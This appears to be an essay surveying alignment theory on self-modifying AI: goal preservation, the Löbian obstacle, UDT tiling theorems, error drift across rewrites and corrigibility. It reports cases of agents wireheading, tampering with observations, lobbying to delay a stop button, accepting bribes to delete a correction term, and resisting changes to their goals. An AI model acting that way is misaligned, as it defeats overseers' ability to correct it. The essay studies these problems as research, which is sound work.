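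These results require an exact match. Skalse and Abate expect small errors about the discount rate or the effects of actions to do less harm, and suggest measuring the distance between reward functions instead of asking only whether they match. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much the size of an error matters, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this work.

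### Reading the source code

An AI that rewrites itself doesn't have to infer its preferences from its behaviour, and neither do designers who have its source code. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the agent would do but nothing about how it decides. Someone who could read the two-boxer's program would see that it holds the contents of the boxes fixed while comparing its options, and that it doesn't value taking both boxes for its own sake. For a program that stores P, U and a decision rule separately, access to the code resolves most of the worry about inferring preferences.

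It doesn't answer the worry about Left and Right. An EDT program might store P′ and U′ under the names "probability" and "utility" and still work well. Training that rewarded only the program's choices would not favour one pair over the other, since both lead to the same choices. A designer could check the stored probabilities against how often things happen, and in the example might find that K1 occurs half the time, not 62.5% of the time. But this check assumes that the stored numbers are meant as beliefs. On Dai's reading, they might instead express how much the agent cares about K1, in which case there is nothing to correct. The check also can't be done for worlds the agent will never observe, which is where a UDT agent's prior matters most.

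Many programs don't store a utility function separately from a decision theory. A trained neural network may have no part that anyone can label as its utility function, and a designer who looks for one must first decide what would count.

A designer may be able to read an AI's program and still not know whether a line in it expresses a preference. Suppose an EDT program contains a line that adds the equivalent of $999,001 to the value of any plan that involves taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the program then takes both boxes by a margin of one dollar. If the line records something the AI values, its CDT successor should keep it. But a programmer who favoured two-boxing might have added it to correct for EDT. In that case the successor should drop it, because CDT takes both boxes anyway.

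## What has been proved about agents that can rewrite themselves

A designer who reads an AI's program may be unable to tell which lines express its preferences. This would matter less if the AI had its own reasons to keep those preferences, and Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would. Suppose an AI whose goal is to win chess games considers adopting a different goal. It can judge the change only by its present goal. A later version with another goal would win fewer games, so the AI keeps its goal and tries to stop anyone else from changing it.

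Several researchers have since tried to turn this argument into theorems. Each theorem makes assumptions about how the world responds to an agent, and some assumptions fail in the situations where decision theories disagree.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that at every step chooses both an action and the program that will make its next choice. In a variant, it chooses its next utility function instead, and the next program is whichever one best serves that function. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor of γ per step. The total from now on is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

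To value a plan, the agent adds up Σ γᵏ · u(hₖ), where hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k. The paper defines three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function u that they use and in how they predict the history h:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present program will go on making the choices whatever it installs.
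- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts the choices of the program that will really be running.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI averages 0.5 per step while it tries to win and would average 0.1 by the original measure once it stopped caring. With γ at 0.9, the three agents value their options as follows:

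| Agent | Keep playing | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives 1 is an optimal plan, because it achieves a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest any plan can have. After the switch, the agent might care only about staying switched on. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself, so it might wreck its own program by accident. A realistic agent installs only programs that act optimally by its original utility function.

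The proof for the realistic agent goes step by step. Suppose the agent considers installing a program that would act badly after some observation that could occur. Its present program does at least as well after every other observation and better after that one, so keeping it has higher expected utility and the agent never installs the bad program. The program it does install also acts optimally, and choosing the next program is one of its acts, so the same argument applies at the next step.

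Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified. But this is also true of an ignorant agent, which estimates that it loses nothing by not modifying itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal plan, including those that break ties at random. It allows harmless changes, such as faster code, even if the utility function doesn't list them.

The guarantee covers only the situations the agent reaches, so the new program might act terribly in others. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the chessboard so that it appears to be winning. An agent that protects its utility function will protect a mistaken one just as firmly against designers who want to correct it.

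### The assumption that excludes Newcomb's predictor

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that what an agent observes depends on its actions and not on which program it has installed. Everitt and colleagues consider this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if nothing outside the agent can interact with its internals.

Newcomb's predictor does that. In the three-day version of the problem, a causal decision theory (CDT) agent leaves a one-boxing program on the machine on Monday because the predictor will examine it on Tuesday. The agent is realistic in the paper's sense, because it uses its present utility function and foresees what the new program will do. Yet it installs a program that, by the agent's own reckoning, will give up $1,000 on Wednesday. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent believes the program itself, and not just its later choice of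 boxes, causes the contents of box B.

Where the assumption holds, the theorem offers some reassurance about changing decision theory. The agent chooses its successor from a list of programs, and the model does not restrict how those programs reason. A CDT agent could therefore install a functional decision theory (FDT) program, provided that the program's acts were as good by the original utility function in every situation it reached. But CDT and FDT lead to different choices mainly when something else in the world models the agent's program or runs a copy of it, and the assumption excludes predictors that read the new program.

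The model also can't distinguish a change of decision theory from a change of utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that, without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A one-boxing successor could therefore be an FDT agent that wants money or an agent that wants to take one box. If the two always acted alike, they would have the same name on the list.

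### Agents that accept a new utility function

That model does not reward an agent for the rewrite itself. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates an agent that is offered such rewards. The paper is about corrigibility, which means that an agent does not resist when authorised people want to change its goals.

The agent runs a car factory in a toy world. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. An ordinary agent diverts effort into lobbying people to delay pressing the button. Holtman adds a correction term to the reward function that compensates the agent for the points it loses when people press the button, and the agent stops lobbying.

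This agent has perfect foresight and is realistic in the sense defined above. Its reward function is stored inside the toy world, where the agent and other things can alter it. In one set of simulations, the agent may change the reward for electric cars before the button press without reducing production. It is indifferent between keeping the reward at 1 and changing it to 0.5 or 1.5, because it would go on building petrol cars in all three cases. It will not raise the reward to 2 or more, because its successor might then build electric cars.

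The agent therefore protects the behaviour it foresees, but its reward values can change. Suppose it raises the reward for each electric car from 1 to 1.5, and someone later offers it a machine that builds 15 electric cars in the time it takes to build 10 petrol cars. The original function gives 15 points for the electric cars and 20 for the petrol cars, while the new one gives 22.5 and 20. The successor accepts an offer that the original agent would have refused. An agent that had foreseen the offer would have rejected the change in reward, but agents outside a simulation can't foresee everything.

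Holtman then adds the Bribal Cat, which appears just before the third step and offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Its successor, which lacks the term, goes back to lobbying. In some simulations the agent starts lobbying before the cat appears, because it foresees the deal and wants to put its successor in a better position.

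A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function makes the agent harder to bribe. Each car is worth 2 points, so the first 5,000 cars only make up for the penalty, and the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. But Holtman warns that an agent with a very large penalty may devote a lot of resources to defending its reward function against remote dangers such as giant meteorites. Someone could also demand two cars from the agent by threatening to alter the function. The cars are worth 4 points, so the agent should hand them over if it thinks there is more than a 0.04% chance that the threat is real.

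Other agents can give an AI a reason to change its utility function. Omohundro allowed that an AI might gain by adding a taste for revenge to its utility function and showing this to potential attackers. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception. In its main example, an AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers fear that it will one day turn them into paperclips. The AI could promise not to, but its later self would have no reason to keep the promise. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

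Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of staying switched on if it keeps its old utility function, and would then make a million paperclips. With the new function, it has a 90% chance of staying on and would make half a million. Keeping the old function yields 100,000 expected paperclips, and replacing it yields 450,000. By Omohundro's argument, the AI should abandon its present goal, because it judges the change by that goal and the change serves it better.

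An AI that values paperclips could adopt a behaviour that produces more of them without changing its utility function. Miller and colleagues describe a case where changing behaviour is not enough. A villain can scan the AI's utility function and will destroy everything the AI values unless it changes that function. They expect an AI to want such a change mainly when it cares how other agents will treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI far more powerful than anything around it would not have this reason to change. They argue that AIs with many evenly matched rivals might abandon almost all of their original utility functions in favour of whatever helps them bargain and survive.

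A successor of this kind passes the endorsement test but fails the utility test. In the earlier examples, a CDT agent protected itself from blackmail by changing its decision theory while keeping its utility function. The AI in Miller and colleagues' story makes itself hate giving in to blackmail, which has a similar effect on blackmailers but gives the AI a new preference. Miller and colleagues say that the choice between causal, evidential and functional decision theory probably matters in such cases, but they choose not to pursue the question.

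### The Löbian obstacle

An agent may be unable to approve a successor that shares its goal, even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later versions, so the property repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that act on proofs instead of probabilities and approve very similar successors with similar goals.

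When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he argued for using proofs because an AI that tests each rewrite on sample problems runs a separate risk of disaster with every rewrite. He said a proof adds no separate risk if its axioms are true, and a computer chip is predictable enough for an AI to prove things about the programs that run on it.

Suppose an agent has a goal G and a proof system T (a set of axioms and rules of inference). It performs an act only if T proves that the act achieves G. It considers building a successor with the same goal, proof system and rule for acting.

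1. The agent knows that the successor will perform an act only after finding a proof in T that the act achieves G.
2. It doesn't know which acts these will be, because the successor may be cleverer or face situations that nobody has foreseen. It must approve the successor without checking every act in advance, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves that an act achieves G, the act really does achieve G.
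4. It has to prove this guarantee in T, since it acts only on what T proves.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. For any statement φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ.
6. The agent can therefore obtain the guarantee only for acts that it has already proved to be good. It is back to checking the successor's acts one at a time.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". There is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Within T, assume that T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, and combining this with the meaning of S, it proves φ. By the first supposition, φ follows. T has therefore proved "if T proves S, then φ", which is equivalent to S, so T proves S. But then T also proves that it proves S, and so it proves φ. The argument works for any φ, so a system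 that proved that all of its own proofs were correct would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, if T₁ is T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. But the successor faces the same obstacle, so it can approve only something weaker than T₀. An agent that started with a hundred such axioms, each about the system built up before it, could approve a successor with ninety-nine, and after a hundred rewrites none would be left. Each successor could prove less than the one before, although an AI usually rewrites itself to become more capable.

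Yudkowsky and Herreshoff find technical ways around the obstacle, but think they have only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They extend their approach to some environments the agent doesn't fully know, and give what they call a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility. They don't settle what decision rule a self-modifying agent should use if it reasons with probabilities.

Yudkowsky conceded in the announcement that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give it is confused about chess. The comparison supports studying simple cases first, though it doesn't show that the solutions will work in real systems. One commenter doubted that they would, arguing that there might be ten billion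 equally plausible models of a future AI and that a result about one of them would probably never apply.

The obstacle arises even when the two agents have the same goal, G, and the same decision theory. An agent that wanted a successor with a different decision theory would also have to prove that the successor's way of choosing serves G.

### A tiling theorem for updateless agents

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would approve a successor like itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives theorems of this kind for updateless decision theory (UDT), but presents them as mathematical sketches. In that paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, which is almost the same as the endorsement test. A claim of trust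 is relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

A policy can be modeled as a table that lists an act for each possible observation. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite other entries in the table. Each of these has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, if a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, the twin would be pretending to use the iron. The *effective policy* of a table is the result of replacing each self-modifying act with its twin, making the changes that act would have made to the other entries, and repeating until no self-modifying acts remain.

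In the three-day version of Newcomb's problem, an agent might plan to rewrite itself on Monday:

| | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | change the Wednesday entry to "one box" | both boxes |
| Effective policy eff(π) | pretend to change it | one box |

The theorem assumes policy fairness, Demski and colleagues' term for the condition that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This is an exact version of the earlier condition that an agent's reward depends on how it behaves. Some such assumption is necessary, because an environment could otherwise give agents lower utility simply for staying the same.

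Under this assumption, UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself:

1. The policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so its effective policy is itself.
2. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility.
3. The agent can choose eff(π) directly, so no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification.

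In the example, both policies are worth $990,000. A UDT 1.1 agent can plan to take one box on Wednesday and will carry out the plan. A CDT agent can't rely on such a plan, because on Wednesday it will reconsider and take both boxes.

Policy fairness allows many cases that Everitt and colleagues' assumption excluded. For example, a predictor may read the agent's code as long as it uses the code only to work out what the agent will do. But the villain with the scanner violates policy fairness because he cares about the utility function itself. An AI that values running CDT for its own sake also violates it.

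Policy fairness also supports the objection that Miller and colleagues answered. In a fair problem, a UDT 1.1 agent that wants to deter blackmail can adopt a policy of refusing and keep its utility function. This works only if other agents respond to the policy it really has. Programmers might be able to inspect an AI's utility function but not verify how it would act in the future. They would then treat two AIs with the same effective policy differently, so changing its utility function could benefit an AI.

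### Trusting choices that have yet to be made

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses all its actions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. No real agent could plan for every possible observation in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't meet the Vingean principle's requirement that an agent be able to trust decisions it can't predict.

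Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is closer to what they want. It considers only its current observation and picks the act with the highest expected utility according to the prior, while remaining uncertain about its acts in other situations, so its choices can clash. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It knows which press it is making. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise.

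Let q be the agent's prior probability that it presses red on the other occasion, and suppose it treats the two presses as independent. Pressing red is then worth $5 × q and pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − q), so it presses red if q is above two thirds. If q is 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. But if the agent can press green the first time and also rewrite itself to press green the second time, it prefers to do that, because it gets $10. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't tile in this problem, although the problem is fair.

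The simplest repair is to assume that such clashes never occur, so that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, the agent also judges each act the policy prescribes to be at least as good. Given this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent then trusts itself only because it believes its decisions are good.

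Their main theorem replaces it with five more detailed assumptions. One is that each self-modifying act can change only one entry in the table, which can't be its own, and can't insert another self-modifying act. The other four appear in the proof. Suppose an agent considers a rewrite today that would force it to do b tomorrow.

1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite today and then doing b tomorrow anyway.
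2. This can't be worth more than the best possible combination of an ordinary act today and any act tomorrow.
3. The agent doesn't know which act tomorrow belongs to the best combination. The assumption of "faith in joint argmax" is that it expects to do at least as well if it knows only that tomorrow's act will be the one from the best combination. (An argmax is the option with the highest value.)
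4. By the assumption of "action coordination", the act from the best combination is also the act that will look best tomorrow, considered separately.
5. The agent knows that it will choose tomorrow's act by the rule of UDT 1.0. It therefore already expects to choose the act that looks best, and doesn't need to force itself.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act today. This theorem, unlike the one for UDT 1.1, describes an agent that thinks about how it will choose tomorrow without knowing what it will choose. The example of the red and green buttons violates the assumption in step 4, because green is part of the best combination but red looks better by itself.

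Demski and colleagues describe their theorem's limits on self-modification as severe. An AI that improves its own code would usually change its behaviour in countless situations at once, but the theorem allows it to change its behaviour in only one. They suspect that a better theorem could relax this limit a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. Their formalism also assumes that self-modification always works.

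They consider step 3 almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to know tomorrow's act, but it must estimate how good that act will be as accurately as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which is known to cause paradoxes unless its beliefs have a special structure.

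Another difficulty is that UDT keeps acting on its prior. A real agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world, because it hasn't had time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method's early probabilities can be almost anything, so a UDT agent that trusted them as its prior would keep acting on judgements it made before it had done any reasoning.

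Demski and colleagues would like an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever that does no harm. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses, then offers the usual deal, with stakes of $10 and $100, on a real toss that lands heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays as though the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues want UDT to treat its mathematical discoveries the same way, but they don't yet know how to define an "observation" when the agent has only been thinking.

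### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski has continued this work in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (abramdemski, 2025), where he recounts that Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate with each other. Demski initially felt strongly that some proof along these lines should work, but didn't develop it seriously for some time.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online manuscript with no named author or date, tries to weaken the assumption in step 3. It argues that a mistake at this step does not grow through the rest of the proof. If the agent misjudges the value of tomorrow's act by at most $100, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it will never value a rewrite at more than $100 above its best ordinary act. The manuscript also argues that such mistakes shrink to zero on average as the agent learns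 from repeated decisions.

For this to work, the agent must learn accurately about its rewards and about which acts are better. The manuscript's argument also requires a condition on how the agent's choices in different situations are related. The choices could be independent, so that how the agent acts in one situation gives no information about how it acts in another. Alternatively, the agent could commit to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, though more and more rarely, but this doesn't help an agent that decides only once.

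Even if the proofs are correct, an average of zero over many decisions still allows rare moments when the agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and a single bad rewrite could be permanent. The result still relies on the fairness assumption and the limit of one changed entry. It also relies on the predecessor and successor sharing one system of probabilities, and what happens if the successor forms its own remains an open question.

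### What the theorems hold fixed

The tiling theorems for UDT all assume a single utility function and a single prior, and show that the agent has no reason to stop using UDT. An agent that meets their conditions doesn't need a successor with a different decision theory, so it doesn't have to pass its preferences to one. When an agent wants to change its decision theory, as a CDT agent does before it meets Newcomb's predictor, at least one of the conditions has failed.

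The theorems also don't capture some changes in preference. In Demski and colleagues' formalism, a self-modification changes the acts listed in a table. It can't directly replace the utility function or the prior, so two successors with different utility functions count as the same if their tables match. In Everitt and colleagues' variant, the agent chooses its next utility function, but a realistic agent cares only about how that function will affect later acts.

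There appears to be no published theorem about passing preferences to a successor with a different decision theory. Such a theorem would begin with an agent that has utility function U, prior P and decision theory D. It would specify what a successor with decision theory D′ must receive, and prove that this successor has the same preference in some sense that doesn't depend on D. Demski and colleagues define trust between any two agents, so the theorem could be stated in their terms.

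The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 can show that the original agent trusts itself, but not which probabilities and utilities to give a CDT successor. The theorem compares policies by their expected utility given that the agent has them, much as evidential decision theory (EDT) compares acts. In the earlier example of an agent that could go Left or Right, two different pairs of probabilities and utilities gave the same ranking under EDT. Replacing one pair with the other also preserves every ranking and every tie between policies, so the theorem holds for both pairs or for neither. Yet a CDT successor would go Left if it received one pair and Right if it received the other.

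## How small errors grow or shrink over many rewrites

An AI that passes its preferences to a successor with a different decision theory has no theorem to guide it, so it may well make a small error. One such error might do little harm, but the successor can write its own successor, and after a hundred rewrites the outcome depends on what each version does with the errors it inherits.

Copying mistakes are the simplest source of error. Even an agent that copies perfectly can lose something between rewrites, because it updates on what it sees or because its later versions can calculate things the first couldn't.

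### Copying errors

A simple model shows how much can depend on the treatment of old errors. It is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let dₙ be the distortion after n rewrites:

dₙ₊₁ = k · dₙ + e

Here e is the new error that each rewrite adds, and k is the share of the old distortion that survives a rewrite. Suppose there is no distortion at the start, and choose the scale so that at 1 the successor pursues something quite different from what the first agent wanted. With e = 0.01, the distortion grows as follows:

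| k | After 10 rewrites | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,378 |

If k is below 1, the distortion never rises above e/(1 − k), however many rewrites there are. If k is 1.1, the distortion passes 1 at the 26th rewrite, and values above 1 only mean that nothing of the original preference is left.

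The figures in the table are for errors that all point the same way. If each error is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, many of them cancel out. With k = 1, the typical distortion after 100 rewrites is then 0.1 instead of 1. With k = 1.1, it is still about 300.

An AI could keep k small by storing the original preferences and checking every successor against them. If each check removes half of the accumulated difference, k is 0.5. Checking a successor only against its immediate predecessor is much weaker. It can lower e by catching new errors, but it can't distinguish inherited errors from the original preferences, so k stays at 1. An agent that protects whatever goal it now has, as Omohundro expected, would preserve inherited errors in the same way.

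Distortion can also compound. Suppose an AI slightly undervalues one of its concerns and so spends less effort checking that part of its successor. The successor undervalues the concern more and checks for it even less in its own successor. Something similar could happen if each version reinterprets a description of the previous version's goals using its own slightly altered concepts. In both cases k may be above 1.

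A computer can copy a file with almost no errors, but the preference written in it may still change, because a causal decision theory (CDT) agent and a functional decision theory (FDT) agent can read the same rule against bringing about deaths in different ways. Comparing the files would miss this change. Comparing the successor's choices with those of the original program would instead flag too much, since it would pick out every case in which the two decision theories disagree, whether or not the preference had changed. If the AI corrected all of these cases, it would undo the change of decision theory.

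An AI might change its decision theory only once and distort its preferences by 0.3 in doing so. After five more rewrites, less than 0.01 of that distortion would remain if k = 0.5, but all of it would remain if k = 1. Son of CDT behaves like the k = 1 case because every later version keeps the same cut-off date.

### Rewrites that cover only foreseen problems

An agent that updates on evidence can also lose out when it copies everything correctly. When the coin in the counterfactual mugging lands heads, such an agent stops giving weight to the world where it landed tails. A single complete rewrite prevents this by making the successor do, in every situation, whatever looked best at the time of the rewrite. A partial rewrite covers only the problems the agent has foreseen, and the agent keeps updating in all others.

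Suppose a CDT agent foresees that Omega will toss a coin, so it adds a line to its program instructing its later self to pay the $10. Then a stranger who predicts just as well offers the same deal on the roll of a die, but the agent hears of it only after the die has landed on the losing side. No line in its program covers dice, so it refuses.

Before the roll, a policy of paying was worth $45 in expectation and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so the gap in the program has an expected cost of $45. Twenty unforeseen deals would cost $900. The agent can add a line about dice afterwards, which protects it on later rolls but recovers nothing from the first. The total therefore depends on how many new kinds of deal the agent meets, and the losses add up as errors do when k is 1.

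The agent preferred to be bound in the one case it foresaw, and it failed to bind itself in the others because it hadn't thought of them. This suggests that it lost something by its own standards. Someone who thinks the agent should refuse the mugging will deny this, because refusing saved $10 once the die had landed.

A complete rewrite uses a general rule instead of a list, so it doesn't need a line about dice. But at the time of the rewrite, the agent must already have a view about deals it has never imagined. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, compares this to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules forbid it. One can fill such gaps by definition, but he suspects that the most intuitive definitions bring some updating back in.

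Soto also argues that only complete updatelessness is stable. An agent that maximises expected utility will build a successor identical to itself only if it decides everything from its current prior and keeps that prior forever. Keeping the prior forever also makes any mistake in it permanent.

### Later versions that can calculate more

Mathematical facts cause the same problem as coin flips. Suppose Omega offers the usual deal but uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. An AI that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so the expected value of paying is again $45.

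An updateless decision theory (UDT) agent can ignore a coin by leaving the result out of its calculation. It can't always leave out a digit of π, because it might work out the digit in the course of looking for the best policy. In 2016 Garrabrant proposed to get round this by limiting how long the agent may calculate before it chooses a policy, and then argued that an AI which rewrites itself as it grows does this anyway:

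1. A version of the agent with little computing power works out what it can.
2. It treats the results of all longer calculations as observations it has yet to make, and chooses a policy that assigns an act to each way they might turn out.
3. Such a policy is itself a program, which takes in those results and produces an act. The limited version is therefore choosing which program to run once it has more computing power.
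4. An agent that rewrites itself while its computing power grows makes the same choice. Its later version is the program that the early version wanted to become, and it is also updateless about everything the early version could not calculate.

By this argument, an agent doesn't have to start with UDT to become updateless about later calculations. Garrabrant adds that the argument doesn't specify how the limited version chooses, so CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) would each have their own updateless descendant. The first version's decision theory and mistakes then affect what all the later versions do.

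Handing over in this way is harder than committing to a policy about a coin, because a weak agent is giving control to a stronger one that it doesn't understand, rather than to a simple policy that it does. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* groups this with other cases in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one. The limited agent starts in control because it designs the other, but it may have difficulty staying in control.

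### How long to think before committing

Dai saw a problem with Garrabrant's proposal. Somebody has to decide how long the first version thinks before it commits, and choosing either a short or a long time can go wrong.

If an AI thinks too little before it commits, its judgements are unreliable. Suppose that, after very little reasoning, it gives a 30% probability to 17 × 23 being 401 and 70% to the correct answer, 391. Omega offers the usual deal, in which the AI pays $10 if the answer is 391 and wins $100 if it is 401. By the AI's estimates, agreeing to pay is worth 0.3 × $100 − 0.7 × $10 = $23, so it commits. It then loses $10 in every deal of this kind, although a little more arithmetic would have shown that it could not win the $100.

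If an AI thinks too long, it learns facts it would have been better off ignoring. For example, an AI that has already found that the trillionth digit is odd will refuse a deal that was worth $45 to it beforehand.

The stakes are higher when AIs bargain with each other. Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. An AI that thinks hard about its rival may learn that the rival has committed to driving straight, in which case its best response is to swerve. If it had committed first, the rival might have swerved instead. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit early and with little thought, and if both do so, they crash. Dai fears a harmful arms race in which each builder gives its AI less time to think than would otherwise be best.

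Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents don't need to fear information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but replies that the earlier self must still decide in advance which information should affect the agent's actions, using early beliefs that may be badly wrong.

Someone replied to Dai by suggesting that the thinking time be left as an adjustable number, and that people try to prove an agent does well if the number is high enough and the problems lie far enough in the future. They conceded that this would help people study what a solution would look like but would not provide one.

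In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski lets an early stage of a program that uses logical induction choose the policy for later stages. This helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can calculate more than the predictor. An agent that works out the predictor's conclusion will regard the contents of the boxes as settled and take both, and the predictor may foresee that. The early stage hasn't done the calculation, so it can still assign probabilities that link the choice to the prediction, and can choose a policy of taking one box. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that an agent can achieve more than this partial updatelessness.

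Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", because it forms before the agent has had time to think. They suggest a way to tell when the agent can act on what it learns later. For any policy φ, one can split the expected utility by observation:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)

The agent can safely act on an observation if what it does there has almost no effect on how likely each observation is, or on how well things go after other observations. For example, taking an umbrella when it rains doesn't change what happens on dry days, so the agent can treat the rain as a fact. Paying Omega on heads changes the payoff on tails by $100, so the agent should stick to its prior in that case.

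In mathematics, it is unclear what counts as an observation, so Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's entire list of beliefs. But a sentence stating all those beliefs is longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability so far, so the agent can't estimate how likely it is to end up with them. They describe an unpublished method by Sam Eisenstat that extends the agent's probabilities to such long sentences, but say other problems remain.

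Soto thinks real agents will settle for a compromise in which a small program recommends policies to a larger one and learns much more slowly than it does. If the small program recommends paying Omega, the larger one will pay for a long time, until that recommendation changes. In the model, this allows k to fall slightly below 1 for mistakes in the early beliefs, but the agent is no longer completely stable. He doubts that anyone can do fundamentally better, because an agent can't both act on a piece of information and ignore it.

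### Successors that correct their own errors

More hopefully, each version may want to repair the errors it inherits. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that corrigible agents would do so. He uses the word broadly, for AI systems that help people stay in control and find and correct mistakes in those systems.

An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it holds a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Christiano concludes that a wide range of imperfect starting points lead towards the same good result, and calls this range a basin of attraction.

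In the model's terms, Christiano assumes that k is at least 1 for ordinary agents and below 1 for corrigible ones, unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility itself. Suppose this happens at a distortion of 0.1, with k equal to 0.5 below that point and 1.1 above it. With the usual error of 0.01 per rewrite, the distortion settles at 0.02. But one bad rewrite that adds 0.1 raises it to 0.11, and it passes 1 after 18 more rewrites. A commenter on the argument described a space probe that reprograms itself on instructions from the ground. The engineers can correct almost any mistake by radio, unless they upload a program that stops the probe from receiving instructions.

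Much therefore depends on whether corrigibility survives each rewrite. Nayebi (2026) requires that any successor a corrigible agent builds also respect commands to shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to build this in. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update to its goals without penalty, and it receives the same reward for accepting the update. If it expects 10 points from blocking, it gets 10 for accepting, so it gains nothing by resisting. An extension of the method covers any new agents the agent creates. In two experiments in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended.

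Max Harms made a related case in *0. CAST* (2024), which recommends making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He expected almost-corrigible systems to help people make them more corrigible, but his hopes depended on this effect being strong enough. He has since warned that picturing a basin, in which such systems move toward full corrigibility, hides a difficulty. A small change to a program can greatly change how corrigible it is, and a small gain in corrigibility may require rewriting almost the whole program. A change that large could take a system out of the basin, and replacing an AI's decision theory might be such a change.

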